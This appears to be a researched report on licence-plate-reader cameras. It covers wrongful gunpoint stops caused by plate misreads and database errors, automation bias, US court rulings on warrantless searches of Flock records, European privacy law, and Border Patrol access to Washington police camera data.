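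### Misreads in Toledo and Sherwood

On 11 April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, photographed Brandon Upchurch's red Dodge pickup. The software read a 7 on the plate as a 2, and the resulting number matched the plate of a stolen Chevrolet Malibu. An officer with a police dog found the truck and pulled it over. The Toledo Police Department's *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (2024), a video briefing released 12 days later, acknowledges that the camera had misread the plate and that neither the plate nor the truck was stolen.

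The officer could have noticed the mistake from the plate or from the vehicle, since a tan Malibu looks nothing like a red pickup. According to Upchurch's lawsuit, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025), department rules required him to check the plate by eye. The suit alleges that he instead took cover behind his car door, pointed his gun and ordered Upchurch to throw out the keys. When the officer called for backup, he read out the truck's real plate number, and the dispatcher apparently told him it was not stolen. He continued because "he believed that there was something more to the situation", based on Upchurch's behaviour.

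Upchurch had at first refused to turn off the engine or get out, and kept asking why the police had stopped him, according to Business Insider's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*. The suit says the officer didn't tell his colleagues that the plates did not match. He released the dog, which bit Upchurch, and Upchurch spent several hours in jail. Upchurch eventually faced three charges, including obstruction and resisting arrest, but all three were dismissed that August. The misread explains why the stop began, but not why it continued after the officer had read out the correct number. By then, the main remaining ground for suspicion was Upchurch's reaction to being stopped at gunpoint without explanation.

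The police chief, Mike Troendle, told a council committee that it was "not a good use of the canine in my opinion", WTOL, a local television station, reported. An internal investigation cleared the officers over the dog attack, but the dog's handler received a verbal reprimand for failing to verify the plate, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’*

Both Atlanta Black Star articles present the case as an example of racially biased technology, citing a study of facial recognition. That study has little relevance to software that reads plate characters. Bias could still affect which drivers officers treat as dangerous, but the institute's list doesn't systematically record drivers' race, so it can't show whether this happens.

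Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* describes how police in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped an SUV on 11 February 2026 after a camera misread the X at the end of its plate as a Y. One officer ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed them, and a second officer did the same to the driver's partner, while their six-week-old baby was alone in the back. A dispatcher then radioed that nobody had reported the plate stolen.

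Unlike the officer in Toledo, the Sherwood police released the couple once they understood the mistake. They had the right information within minutes, but by then they had already drawn their guns.

### Why officers act on alerts they could check

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took the wrong action about 65% of the time.

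The second result is closer to what happened in Sherwood, where the plate itself contradicted the alert. Students at a screen face none of the danger of a traffic stop, but experience does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. An automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots shut down the engine, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions could not prevent automation bias.

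Officers can also easily misread a plate. If six of its seven characters match the alert, a quick look may convince an officer that all seven do. Roseville reduces this risk by having officers read the plate aloud to a dispatcher.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Officers learn to treat a stolen car as a high-risk stop because the driver may be armed. Drawing a gun first protects the officer if the alert is right but puts most of the risk on an innocent driver if it is wrong. In Toledo, the officer seems to have doubted the camera himself. Body-camera footage recorded him telling a colleague after the arrest that he thought it had "mis-hit", according to Business Insider.

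### Entries that local police can't remove

Between August 2025 and April 2026, the institute's list records three Colorado drivers whom police stopped repeatedly because of wrong hot-list entries. *Colorado Man Keeps Getting Pulled Over by Police Thanks to a Typo*, from Guessing Headlights, describes the case of one of them, Kyle Dausman. Colorado plates use both the letter O and the numeral 0, and someone had entered a suspect's plate in the state database both ways. One version matched the plate on Dausman's truck, which the cameras read correctly every time.

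After Dausman was stopped twice, police in Cherry Hills Village, a Denver suburb, turned off the alert in their own system. They could not delete the state entry, so other forces kept receiving alerts. The state patrol traced the error to a court clerk in Gilpin County, who had submitted the wrong plate when a suspect missed a court date, and said that only Gilpin County could correct it. The county told Dausman he would need to give the suspect's name. Wilkins reports in *Man Trapped in Dystopian Nightmare Thanks to AI Surveillance Cameras* that no agency would tell him the name because the case was still active.

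After his story appeared on television, other Colorado drivers said the same thing had happened to them. Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Grandma Keeps Getting Pulled Over* describes a 76-year-old woman whose valid plate matched an entry for stolen plates, again because of a mix-up between the letter O and the number 0. A state database could reduce the harm by letting any police force attach a warning to an entry, so that the next officer would know which truck to ignore even before the county corrected the entry.

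The institute says that officers sometimes enter several versions of a plate on purpose, partly because the software can misread characters. Some of the mistakes it classes as human may therefore have come from officers trying to compensate for the software's errors.

The two kinds of error combined in a stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026. Police tracked Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, for days, then detained him and his wife over a Range Rover he was reviewing. Its New Jersey plate read 34 10 DTM, while the plate reported stolen was 34 03 DTM, with the middle digits printed small on both. As Schneier recounts, the police record and Flock's software both left out the small digits, so both had only 34 DTM. If either had included them, the two numbers would not have matched exactly. In The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes*,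 Feder blames both the police and Flock.

The consequences can be worse when the entry concerns a violent crime. On 6 August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell's car with guns drawn after a Flock alert linked it to a homicide in nearby Milwaukee. They then called the Milwaukee police, who no longer wanted the car but had failed to remove the alert. Newell said it was the second such stop that week (Quirk and Hanson, 2026, *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*).

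### Searching by a car's appearance

Police can also search Flock's records without knowing a plate number. Software classifies each photographed vehicle by features such as make, colour and body type, and stores these labels with the time and place. An officer can, for example, search for every red Alfa Romeo that passed certain cameras in the past hour and look through the photographs. According to Belanger's *Technology Gone Wrong* (2026), Flock has called the combined features, which can include decals and bumper stickers, a "Vehicle Fingerprint".

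Most searches are less certain than the name suggests. An unusual sticker might narrow the results to one car, but a make and colour usually match many. Suppose the cameras photograph ten red Alfa Romeos in the hour after a crime. An officer who picks one on colour and make alone has a one in ten chance of being right if the suspect's car is among them, and no chance if the suspect avoided the cameras.

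On 26 November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking at gunpoint. They tried to stop one, but it sped away before they could read its plate. A Flock camera five miles away photographed a red Alfa Romeo 23 seconds after the attempted stop, the Times of San Diego reported. The car that fled would have had to travel at about 780 mph to get there in that time. A detective wrote that he recognised the photographed car by its red paint and black tinted windows.

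Officers followed up the photograph and found three men from the car at a cigar lounge. The officers brought the victim, who identified one of the men, Hugo Parra, by his jacket, beard and skin colour. The victim had described a grey hoodie, but Parra was wearing a white one. A search of the car found no weapons. The driver, Ariel Beltran, got out on bail the next day, but Parra, a passenger who was on probation, spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

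Police had used the Flock result to find the men they showed the victim, so the identification did not independently confirm that result, though it may have seemed to. The location evidence was much stronger. The photograph had a timestamp, Beltran's route had passed other Flock cameras, and the men's phones held location data. Parra and Beltran said in their claims against the city that police could have checked their account against these records.

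The four longest detentions in the institute's list, from 12 days to about a month, all followed attempts to connect someone to an earlier incident, such as a shooting, a police chase or a fatal accident. None is listed as the result of a misread character. A misread is usually discovered as soon as someone looks up the real plate, but a lookup can't clear a driver whose car merely resembles a suspect's, so the driver needs an alibi and may have to find one from jail.

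### What US courts require before a stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop a car briefly, police need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. A court may treat a stop as an arrest if officers use enough force, even if they release the driver a few minutes later.

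The leading case on plate readers is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2014. A patrol car's reader had misread one digit on Denise Green's plate and matched her burgundy Lexus to a stolen grey truck. The photograph was too blurry to read. A sergeant who heard the radio call pulled up behind Green but didn't compare her plate with the listed number before stopping her. Several officers pointed guns at her, and she had to kneel while they handcuffed her.

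A lower court ruled for the city without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a jury could find the stop unreasonable because nobody had verified the alert. The court held that a jury could also find that the officers used too much force or arrested Green without probable cause, since suspicion that a car is stolen does not by itself show that its driver is dangerous. The court did not rule that police may never act on an unverified alert. Its decision is binding only in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California but not Ohio, Arkansas or Colorado.

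Officers have a better defence when the database itself is wrong. In *John Cook v. David Boss*, an Ohio case described by Nalbandian (2025), an officer ran a routine check on a truck, found it listed as stolen, and stopped and handcuffed the driver, John Cook. Cook had recovered the truck himself but had not told the Cleveland police, according to Casemine, a legal research site. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the officers because of *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established.

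The two rulings are compatible. The sergeant in San Francisco could have discovered the mistake by reading the plate in front of him, whereas the Ohio officer's lookup had returned the wrong answer. By the same reasoning, Dausman would probably struggle to win damages from the first officer who stopped him, but he would have a stronger claim against an officer who already knew about the mistake.

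A bad record can also lead to a conviction for an unrelated offence. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police in Alabama arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier, and found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence because the error was isolated negligence. It distinguished such errors from reckless or systemic ones, so courts might exclude evidence if a police force knew that its hot list was full of errors and did nothing.

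### What drivers have recovered

San Francisco settled with Green for $495,000. Aurora, Colorado, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million to a woman and four girls. Police had held them at gunpoint in 2020 after an alert wrongly matched their car to a stolen motorcycle that had the same plate number in another state.

Upchurch settled for far less, receiving $35,000 in October 2025 after suing for at least $75,000, according to da Costa in *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. By then he had lost his lawn-care and forklift jobs, sold the truck and faced eviction. Da Costa also mentions a $45,000 settlement in California and others for undisclosed amounts. These few cases don't show what a typical driver would receive, and many drivers with no injury or lost income probably never find a lawyer willing to sue.

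A driver who sues the city instead of the officer avoids qualified immunity, but federal civil rights law doesn't make a city automatically liable for an employee's violation. The driver has to show that a city policy, custom or failure to train caused it, which is why Upchurch's suit alleged that Toledo had trained its officers badly.

Other claims are unresolved. San Diego rejected claims from Parra and Beltran for $1.5 million each, and their lawyer said he would sue. Newell lost two jobs because of the Brookfield stop and hired a lawyer, according to WCPO's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026).

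One driver is also suing the vendor, Flock Safety. A police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a $25 package and cited Flock's records of her car as proof. *Denver woman sues police, Flock Safety after being falsely accused* (Prentzel and Lenz, 2026) reports that Elser alleges the warrantless tracking violated her constitutional rights. A ruling in her favor on that ground might not help a driver who sues because Flock's software misread a plate.

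### Is verification the officer's job?

Flock says its alerts are only investigative leads, according to Focal News' *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (2026). On this view, officers are responsible for checking an alert before acting on it. Some police forces tell their officers much the same. Officials in Morristown, Tennessee, where police held two grandparents at gunpoint after a misread, warn that cameras "will occasionally misread plates", according to Landes, in *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*.

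The argument is largely right for misreads. Comparing two plates takes seconds, and would have spared both Upchurch and the couple in Sherwood. But an officer who compared Dausman's plate with the alert would have found a perfect match. His local police chief told reporters that the officers "did what they were supposed to do", which may be true, because the required check could not reveal the error. Newell's plate also matched, but a call to Milwaukee before the stop would have revealed the error, and officers could have followed the car while a dispatcher made the call. In San Diego, the police had no suspect's plate to compare, so the useful check was the time on the photograph.

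Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) reports that an officer in Gunnison, Colorado, stopped a car at gunpoint after a dispatcher had twice told him it was not stolen. The department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts. That removes the risk of another such stop, but it also means missing the stolen cars that the cameras identify correctly.

Flock's version of the argument is weaker because the company designs and markets its alerts. Comparing the vehicles as well as the plates, for example, could have prevented the alert that matched a red pickup to a tan Malibu. According to Belanger, a 2024 presentation for North Carolina's State Bureau of Investigation promoted the system as a way to "build stronger cases with less information upfront". That encourages police to treat a result as evidence, which is hard to reconcile with calling it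 only a lead.

If instructions don't reliably overcome automation bias, telling officers to be careful will prevent only some wrongful stops. A police force could instead send each alert to a dispatcher, who would release it to patrol cars only after comparing the photograph with the listed plate and vehicle. This would keep most misreads from reaching officers. Incorrect list entries would still get through unless the dispatcher also called the agency that made them.

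## Norfolk and Tulsa: when searching plate records needs a warrant

Many of the wrongful stops began with an alert about a car that had just passed a camera. Police can also search stored reads to see where a car has been over the past few weeks, and drivers may object to that even if every read is correct. In 2026, two federal trial judges disagreed on whether the US Constitution limits this practice. In January, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld Norfolk's cameras in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out the evidence against a driver because a sheriff's deputy had looked up a month of her car's movements without a warrant.

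### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, so a court first has to decide whether the police carried one out. A search normally requires a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause, though there are exceptions for emergencies and some other situations. If looking up a car's plate records isn't a search, the amendment doesn't stop an officer from doing it out of curiosity.

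Courts mostly use a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a phone booth. Under this test, police carry out a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that the person actually held and that society accepts as reasonable. Reading a number plate does not meet this test, because drivers have to display it where anyone can read it. Even the people suing Norfolk did not argue that a single photograph of a plate violated their rights.

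The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to whole journeys in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and followed its signal to a cabin. The court held that this was not a search, because anyone along the road could have watched the car go by. It left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" might require different rules, and both 2026 rulings refer to that phrase.

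In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for four weeks. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had physically interfered with the car, which a roadside camera does not do. But five of the nine justices, in two separate opinions, thought that tracking a car for so long could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though the car was in public view.

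A majority adopted that idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant, 12,898 points in all, or about 101 a day. The court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", but said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. Both sides in a plate-reader case can therefore quote *Carpenter*, and they argue largely about whether a network of cameras is more like a security camera or phone location records.

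The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on phone records again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), between the two plate-reader rulings. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* dealt with days or months of records, while *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours. The justices held 6–3 that obtaining even a few hours of records was a search.

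### How harmless observations might add up

Lawyers challenging plate readers rely on an aggregation argument, often called the mosaic theory. If a camera records a car near a hospital at nine one Tuesday, the driver might work there, be visiting someone, or just be passing. If the car is there at nine every Tuesday for five weeks, and near the same pharmacy an hour later, the driver is probably having treatment. Each photograph is equally public, but together they suggest something the driver may not have told anyone. In *Jones*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed many trips that a GPS record would expose, including visits to a psychiatrist, a mosque and a criminal defence lawyer.

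The argument also depends on how much work surveillance takes. Police have always been free to follow a suspect's car, but following one for a month takes a team of officers, so they seldom did it, and people could reasonably assume it wasn't happening to them. A camera network records everybody and lets the police decide later whose movements to look up, including movements from before they suspected anyone.

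If no single photograph is a search, it is hard to say how many make one, and Davis thought it impossible to name a number. Officers would also struggle to apply a numerical limit, because they can't know before typing in a plate whether the system will return three records or three hundred. A court could instead base the rule on the period requested, for example by requiring a warrant for records more than a day old. Officers could follow such a rule, although any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

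### Norfolk: 75 places in a city of 66 square miles

Norfolk's police run 176 Flock cameras, which photograph nearly every car that passes. The cameras are in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, near motorway ramps and on the main routes into the city, with up to four cameras at one junction. Norfolk has more than 1,700 miles of road, so there is roughly one cluster for every 23 miles. The police generally keep the plate records for 21 days, down from 30 before a state law took effect in July 2025.

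Two local residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times, or about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day. The two sides disagreed about whether these totals were too high or too low, and Davis used an average of two to three complete plate reads a day.

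The police had never searched for either plate outside the lawsuit. Davis therefore held that Schmidt and Arrington had standing (a personal stake that entitles someone to sue) to challenge the collection and storage of the photographs, but not searches of them. The city argued that it should therefore win, because photographs that nobody looks at reveal nothing about anyone's movements. Davis said the city would win under that reasoning, but he did not decide whether it was correct. He then considered what the database could reveal if an officer did search it.

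For that he had to compare Norfolk's cameras with a surveillance programme that the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for his region, ruled on in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph about 90% of the city from planes for up to 12 hours a day and keep the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but police could often identify them from other evidence. The court held that looking up these images was a search, because they recorded everyone's movements outdoors in daylight.

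Davis found Norfolk's records much sparser. In a footnote, he compared them to Baltimore's aerial images, each covered by a black sheet with 75 holes punched in it. On days when the cameras caught one of the plaintiffs more than once, the complete reads were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. They did not consistently show where a trip began or ended, or where the driver stopped. The phone in *Carpenter* had produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day, and it went indoors with its owner. Schmidt and Arrington were also among the 5% of drivers the cameras recorded most often, so most people would appear in the records even less.

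The plaintiffs replied that police could fill the gaps. Their experts had used computer models of local traffic to reconstruct a route a driver might have taken. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" argument, reasoning that the more work police must do to reconstruct a journey, the less of it the cameras have recorded. The Baltimore images already contained the full journey and police had to find out whose it was, whereas Norfolk's cameras identify the car by its plate but miss most of the journey.

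This reasoning is more persuasive for the average driver than for someone who lives or worships beside a camera, because a few reads there can reveal more than hundreds on a motorway. Davis accepted that the system could sometimes link a car to one church or show where a trip ended. He answered that police can also lawfully put a single camera outside a church, and that *Carpenter* protects against a record of nearly everything a person does, not the discovery of one fact.

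He also made clear that the result could change. When asked at what point plate readers become too intrusive, he answered "not today" for Norfolk. He wrote that if a city had cameras at corner after corner, the outcome might follow the separate opinions in *Jones*. Davis had refused to dismiss this lawsuit in 2025 because the tracking that Schmidt and Arrington alleged would plausibly have been a violation. They lost after the evidence showed less tracking than they had alleged.

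### Tulsa: a month of travel and a California plate

The Oklahoma case, *United States v. Kyle*, involved an actual search. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, was parked beside a highway when a Mazda SUV with California plates drove past. He followed it and looked up its plate in Flock's national database. He typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though at the time he knew only that the plate came from California, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026).

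The database returned more than 50 records of the car from the past month. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the records showed a short trip from Locust Grove, Oklahoma, to the California-Arizona border and back towards Missouri. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely and gave her a warning. He then told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking. She refused to let him search the car, so he held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found a large quantity of methamphetamine, and prosecutors charged her with intending to sell it.

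Hill found the original traffic stop lawful, but she ruled that Alaniz had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Flock's records and by prolonging the stop. She excluded all evidence gathered after the database search began. Prosecutors will probably struggle to convict Kyle without the drugs. Excluding evidence often benefits the guilty, but courts accept that because it gives police a reason to follow the rules with everyone else.

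Courts that allow such searches often start from *Knotts* and the driver's lack of privacy on a public road. Hill answered that phones also travel through public places, yet the Supreme Court protects their location records. She acknowledged that plate readers record a person's movements in less detail than a phone. But she was troubled that the network, which she called "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", photographs every passing car, suspected or not, and lets police call up the results later for any purpose.

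Her opinion also appeals to everyday experience, in a passage that Reason quotes at length. A friend might mention seeing someone's car near a shop last week, but nobody expects a stranger to produce a log, with photographs, of everywhere the car has been for 30 days and offer it to police across the country. The comparison explains well why a long record feels different from a chance sighting, but it somewhat overstates what Alaniz received, because about 50 sightings in a month leave out most of a car's travels.

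### Testing the explanations

The two cases differ in several ways that might account for the results.

| | Norfolk | Tulsa |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at issue | Recording and storing every passing car | Looking up one car |
| Area covered | One city | Several states |
| Period | 21 days | About a month |
| Records of one car | Two to three a day | More than 50 in all, or at least 1.7 a day |
| Reason for looking up the car | None, as police never did | A California plate |

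The record counts don't support camera density as the reason Kyle won and the Norfolk plaintiffs lost, although Davis relied on it heavily. At two to three complete reads a day, a search for one of the plaintiffs would return about 40 to 60 records over 21 days, which is about what Alaniz got for Kyle. Even if "more than 50" meant 90, Kyle's car would have appeared only three times a day.

The cases differ in geographic reach. A national database can be used to track a car after it leaves town, and Kyle's records showed a journey halfway across the country. But a long journey also leaves longer gaps in the record, sometimes of hundreds of miles. Davis, citing a ruling on cameras along Illinois expressways, thought that knowing which stretches of road a car used reveals much less about a driver's private life than a phone's location does. By that reasoning, Kyle's records might be the less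 intrusive.

The retention period probably made little difference. In October 2025 Virginia's Court of Appeals ruled on a case from when Norfolk still kept reads for 30 days. It found the city's 172 cameras less intrusive than either the phone tracking in *Carpenter* or Baltimore's planes.

Alaniz had a poor reason for the search, which may have influenced how Hill saw the whole system. In law, however, an officer's reason mainly affects whether a search was justified, not whether it was a search. If Alaniz had been looking for a car seen leaving a bank robbery, most of Hill's reasoning would still apply, but Alaniz would have had a much better chance of getting a warrant. The rules for the cameras also differed. Davis noted that Virginia law allows searches of plate records only for certain purposes, such as investigating a crime that police reasonably suspect has happened, and took this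 as some evidence of what the public finds acceptable. Alaniz's search would probably have broken that law.

The judges' standards explain their different rulings more than any of these facts do. Davis asked whether the cameras record all or nearly all of a person's movements, and the gaps meant they did not. Hill asked whether police can passively build up a log of people's whereabouts over an extended period and consult it whenever they like. A log with gaps can meet that description. Kyle would probably have lost under Davis's standard, and Norfolk's police would probably need a warrant under Hill's to look up three weeks of a car's reads.

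Hill could also rely on *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided five months after Davis ruled. If a few hours of phone data can amount to a search, a court can no longer require months of tracking before finding one. Phones still differ from cars, because they record their location far more often and go into people's homes. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, quotes the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who called Hill's ruling "a direct result of Chatrie". *Chatrie* made Hill's conclusion easier to reach but did not require it, and in September another federal judge, Virginia Phillips in California, held that looking up a car in Flock's database is not a search.

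An appeals court could combine the two outcomes by letting police record every car but requiring a warrant to search a car's history. Hot-list alerts would probably continue, since each one reveals only where a car was at one moment. Police could no longer check a car's past on a hunch, but they could still do so without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping.

### Other courts and the appeals

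Hill is in a small minority. Davis wrote that federal and state courts had "almost uniformly" found that neither photographing plates nor querying a database of them is legally a search. Hill acknowledged that three other federal courts in Oklahoma have disagreed with her. The day after her ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit challenging San Jose's cameras under the state constitution, a result Reason considers much more typical.

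Some commentators see more movement in the courts. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state decisions indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. Frank (2026), in *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera*, contrasts Oklahoma with a ruling in Ohio that went the other way. Both headlines could give the impression that courts are evenly split, which the count of decisions does not support. But many of those decisions came before *Chatrie*, and trial judges' rulings don't bind other judges, so a long list of them carries less weight than one appeals court decision.

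Several judges who ruled for the police, as most have, also had doubts. In *United States v. Martin*, a 2024 case about Flock cameras in Richmond, another judge of Davis's court declined to speculate about what the cameras might be able to do in future. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, decided in 2025, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult."

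*Sturdivant* is before the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes the facts. Police investigating robberies around Cleveland knew the make, model and colour of the robber's car, but not its plate. They searched two plate-reader databases for cars of that description and found that Lawrence Sturdivant's car had been near several of the robberies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU filed a brief supporting him on 9 November 2026.

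Requiring a warrant would be more complicated there than in Tulsa. Police had good reason to think that the robber's car was in the records, but they did not suspect a particular driver and would have had to search the records of many innocent people's cars. A warrant for every matching car near the robberies would resemble the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*, and a court would have to decide how narrow the area and times must be.

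The Institute for Justice has appealed the Norfolk ruling to the Fourth Circuit, and Soyfer and Frommer (2026) set out its case in April in *Opening Brief of Appellants*. Outside groups have filed briefs in support. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* says its brief describes how police pool reads from many places in connected databases, which responds to Davis's focus on 75 spots in one city. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* asks the court to treat the programme as a search, which would require the city to justify it but would not automatically make it unlawful.

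The Norfolk appeal was still pending in December 2026. The Supreme Court has also sent *Chatrie* back to the Fourth Circuit, which has scheduled a new argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). The court's judges will therefore have to consider phone and plate records at about the same time. If they accept Norfolk's argument that merely storing photographs is never a search, they can rule for the city without deciding the main question, whether police need a warrant to look someone up.

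Bilyk (2026) reported in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* that the federal appeals court in Chicago was also preparing to take up Illinois's plate readers in September. If appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case.

Flock said that Hill's decision goes against "the overwhelming weight of authority" and that it expects a higher court to overturn it. The company is right about the weight of authority, but it isn't a party to the case and can't appeal. By 7 October the authorities in Oklahoma had not said whether they would appeal, according to Smalley. Federal prosecutors normally have 30 days to appeal an order that excludes evidence, so the deadline would have been in early November unless somebody asked Hill to reconsider. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, which has never decided whether searching plate records needs a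 warrant. It might be able to uphold the result because Alaniz held Kyle too long, without ruling on the Flock search.

### Europe: interference first, then justification

European courts would probably accept quickly that Norfolk's cameras affect privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also applies in Britain, protects private life, and the European Court of Human Rights treats the systematic storage of information about a person as an interference with it. The government must then show that the interference has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is proportionate to that aim. Judges look at how long police keep the data, who can use it and who checks for abuse.

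In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court applied a strict version of this approach to plate readers under the German constitution. It held that checking a plate against a police list interferes with the driver's rights even if there is no match and the system deletes the data immediately. But the court accepted that such checks can be lawful if their purpose is serious enough, and it struck down only parts of the state laws that allowed them.

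A court can find that surveillance interferes with privacy without requiring police to get a warrant. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), police tracked a bombing suspect's movements by GPS for about three months without a judge's prior approval. The European Court of Human Rights found an interference but no violation, because the crimes were very serious, other methods had failed, and German courts could review the surveillance afterwards.

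Data protection law also imposes duties on police, whether or not anyone sues. A plate that can be linked to a driver is personal data, so police in the European Union and Britain must collect it for specified purposes, take no more than those purposes require, and limit how long they keep it. In 2013 Britain's data protection regulator applied similar rules to Hertfordshire's police, who had placed cameras around the small town of Royston so that nobody could drive in or out without being recorded. The regulator ordered the police to stop unless they could justify the scheme, and it did not have to find that the cameras captured the whole of anyone's movements.

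Under these rules, Alaniz's reason for the search would matter as much as the number of records it produced. "Investigation" is hardly a specific purpose, and a plate from another state is weak grounds for examining a month of someone's travel. The outcome for Norfolk is less certain. Britain's police keep reads for 12 months, more than 17 times as long as Norfolk does, and generally don't need a warrant to search them.

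## Who can search the records: the Flock network and Britain's national database

Most American courts let police search plate records without a warrant, so who can look up a car depends mainly on state law, police rules and software settings. A private company, Flock Safety, links the separate records of thousands of American police departments. In Britain, all police forces send their plate records to one national database.

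### How one department's records reach thousands of others

Each Flock customer has a "network", made up of its own cameras and their data. An administrator can keep the data private or share it with individually chosen agencies, with every agency in the state or within a certain distance, or with agencies nationwide. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that administrators turn on the nationwide option, called national lookup, by ticking one box. Sinclair (2025) reported that the police chief of SeaTac, a city near Seattle, told the city council that national lookup helps officers follow a suspect who has driven to another state.

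Shops, malls and neighbourhood associations also buy Flock cameras, and many share the data with police. In Yakima, Washington, police could search cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some in other states. Flock says private customers can't search police data.

To run a search, an officer enters a plate, part of a plate or a description of the car, chooses a period, and types a reason. The software accepts almost any text as a reason, and Flock did not let departments require a case number as well until July 2025. One search can cover thousands of networks. The police in Renton, another Seattle suburb, had a list of 91 organisations that shared networks with them, but their searches reached as many as 6,511.

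For each search, Flock logs the officer's name and agency, the time, the plate, the reason and the number of networks searched. Each department can download one monthly report on its own officers' searches and another on outsiders' searches of its cameras. Neither report includes the results, so a supervisor can see that someone looked up a car but not what they learned. Some departments had never looked at the reports. When the university's researchers requested them from Sedro-Woolley, the city replied that it had never run either one.

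### Border Patrol searches in Washington State

A Washington law called Keep Washington Working bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. Researchers requested Flock records from 48 agencies in the state to find out whether federal immigration officers were using the cameras anyway. They found that at least eight agencies had given the U.S. Border Patrol direct access to their networks at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly given it access.

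The records don't show how the Border Patrol gained access to those ten departments' data. The departments may have turned on national lookup without realising that it included federal agencies, or Flock may have given the Border Patrol access. In either case, a careful administrator could easily have missed it. The sharing reports for Renton and Prosser list no organisation outside Washington, but Border Patrol searches appear in both departments' logs. At least two departments said they had not known about the access, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams*.

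Federal agents can also ask a local officer to run searches for them. Someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches of 89 networks in May 2025 and gave "ICE" as the reason, presumably meaning Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Officers in other states ran thousands of searches that covered Washington cameras, with reasons such as "immigration" and "criminal alien". Allowing only Washington agencies to search helped but did not prevent every immigration-related search. Olympia and Mount Vernon had this restriction and found no such searches in their logs, but Lynnwood had it too and found some.

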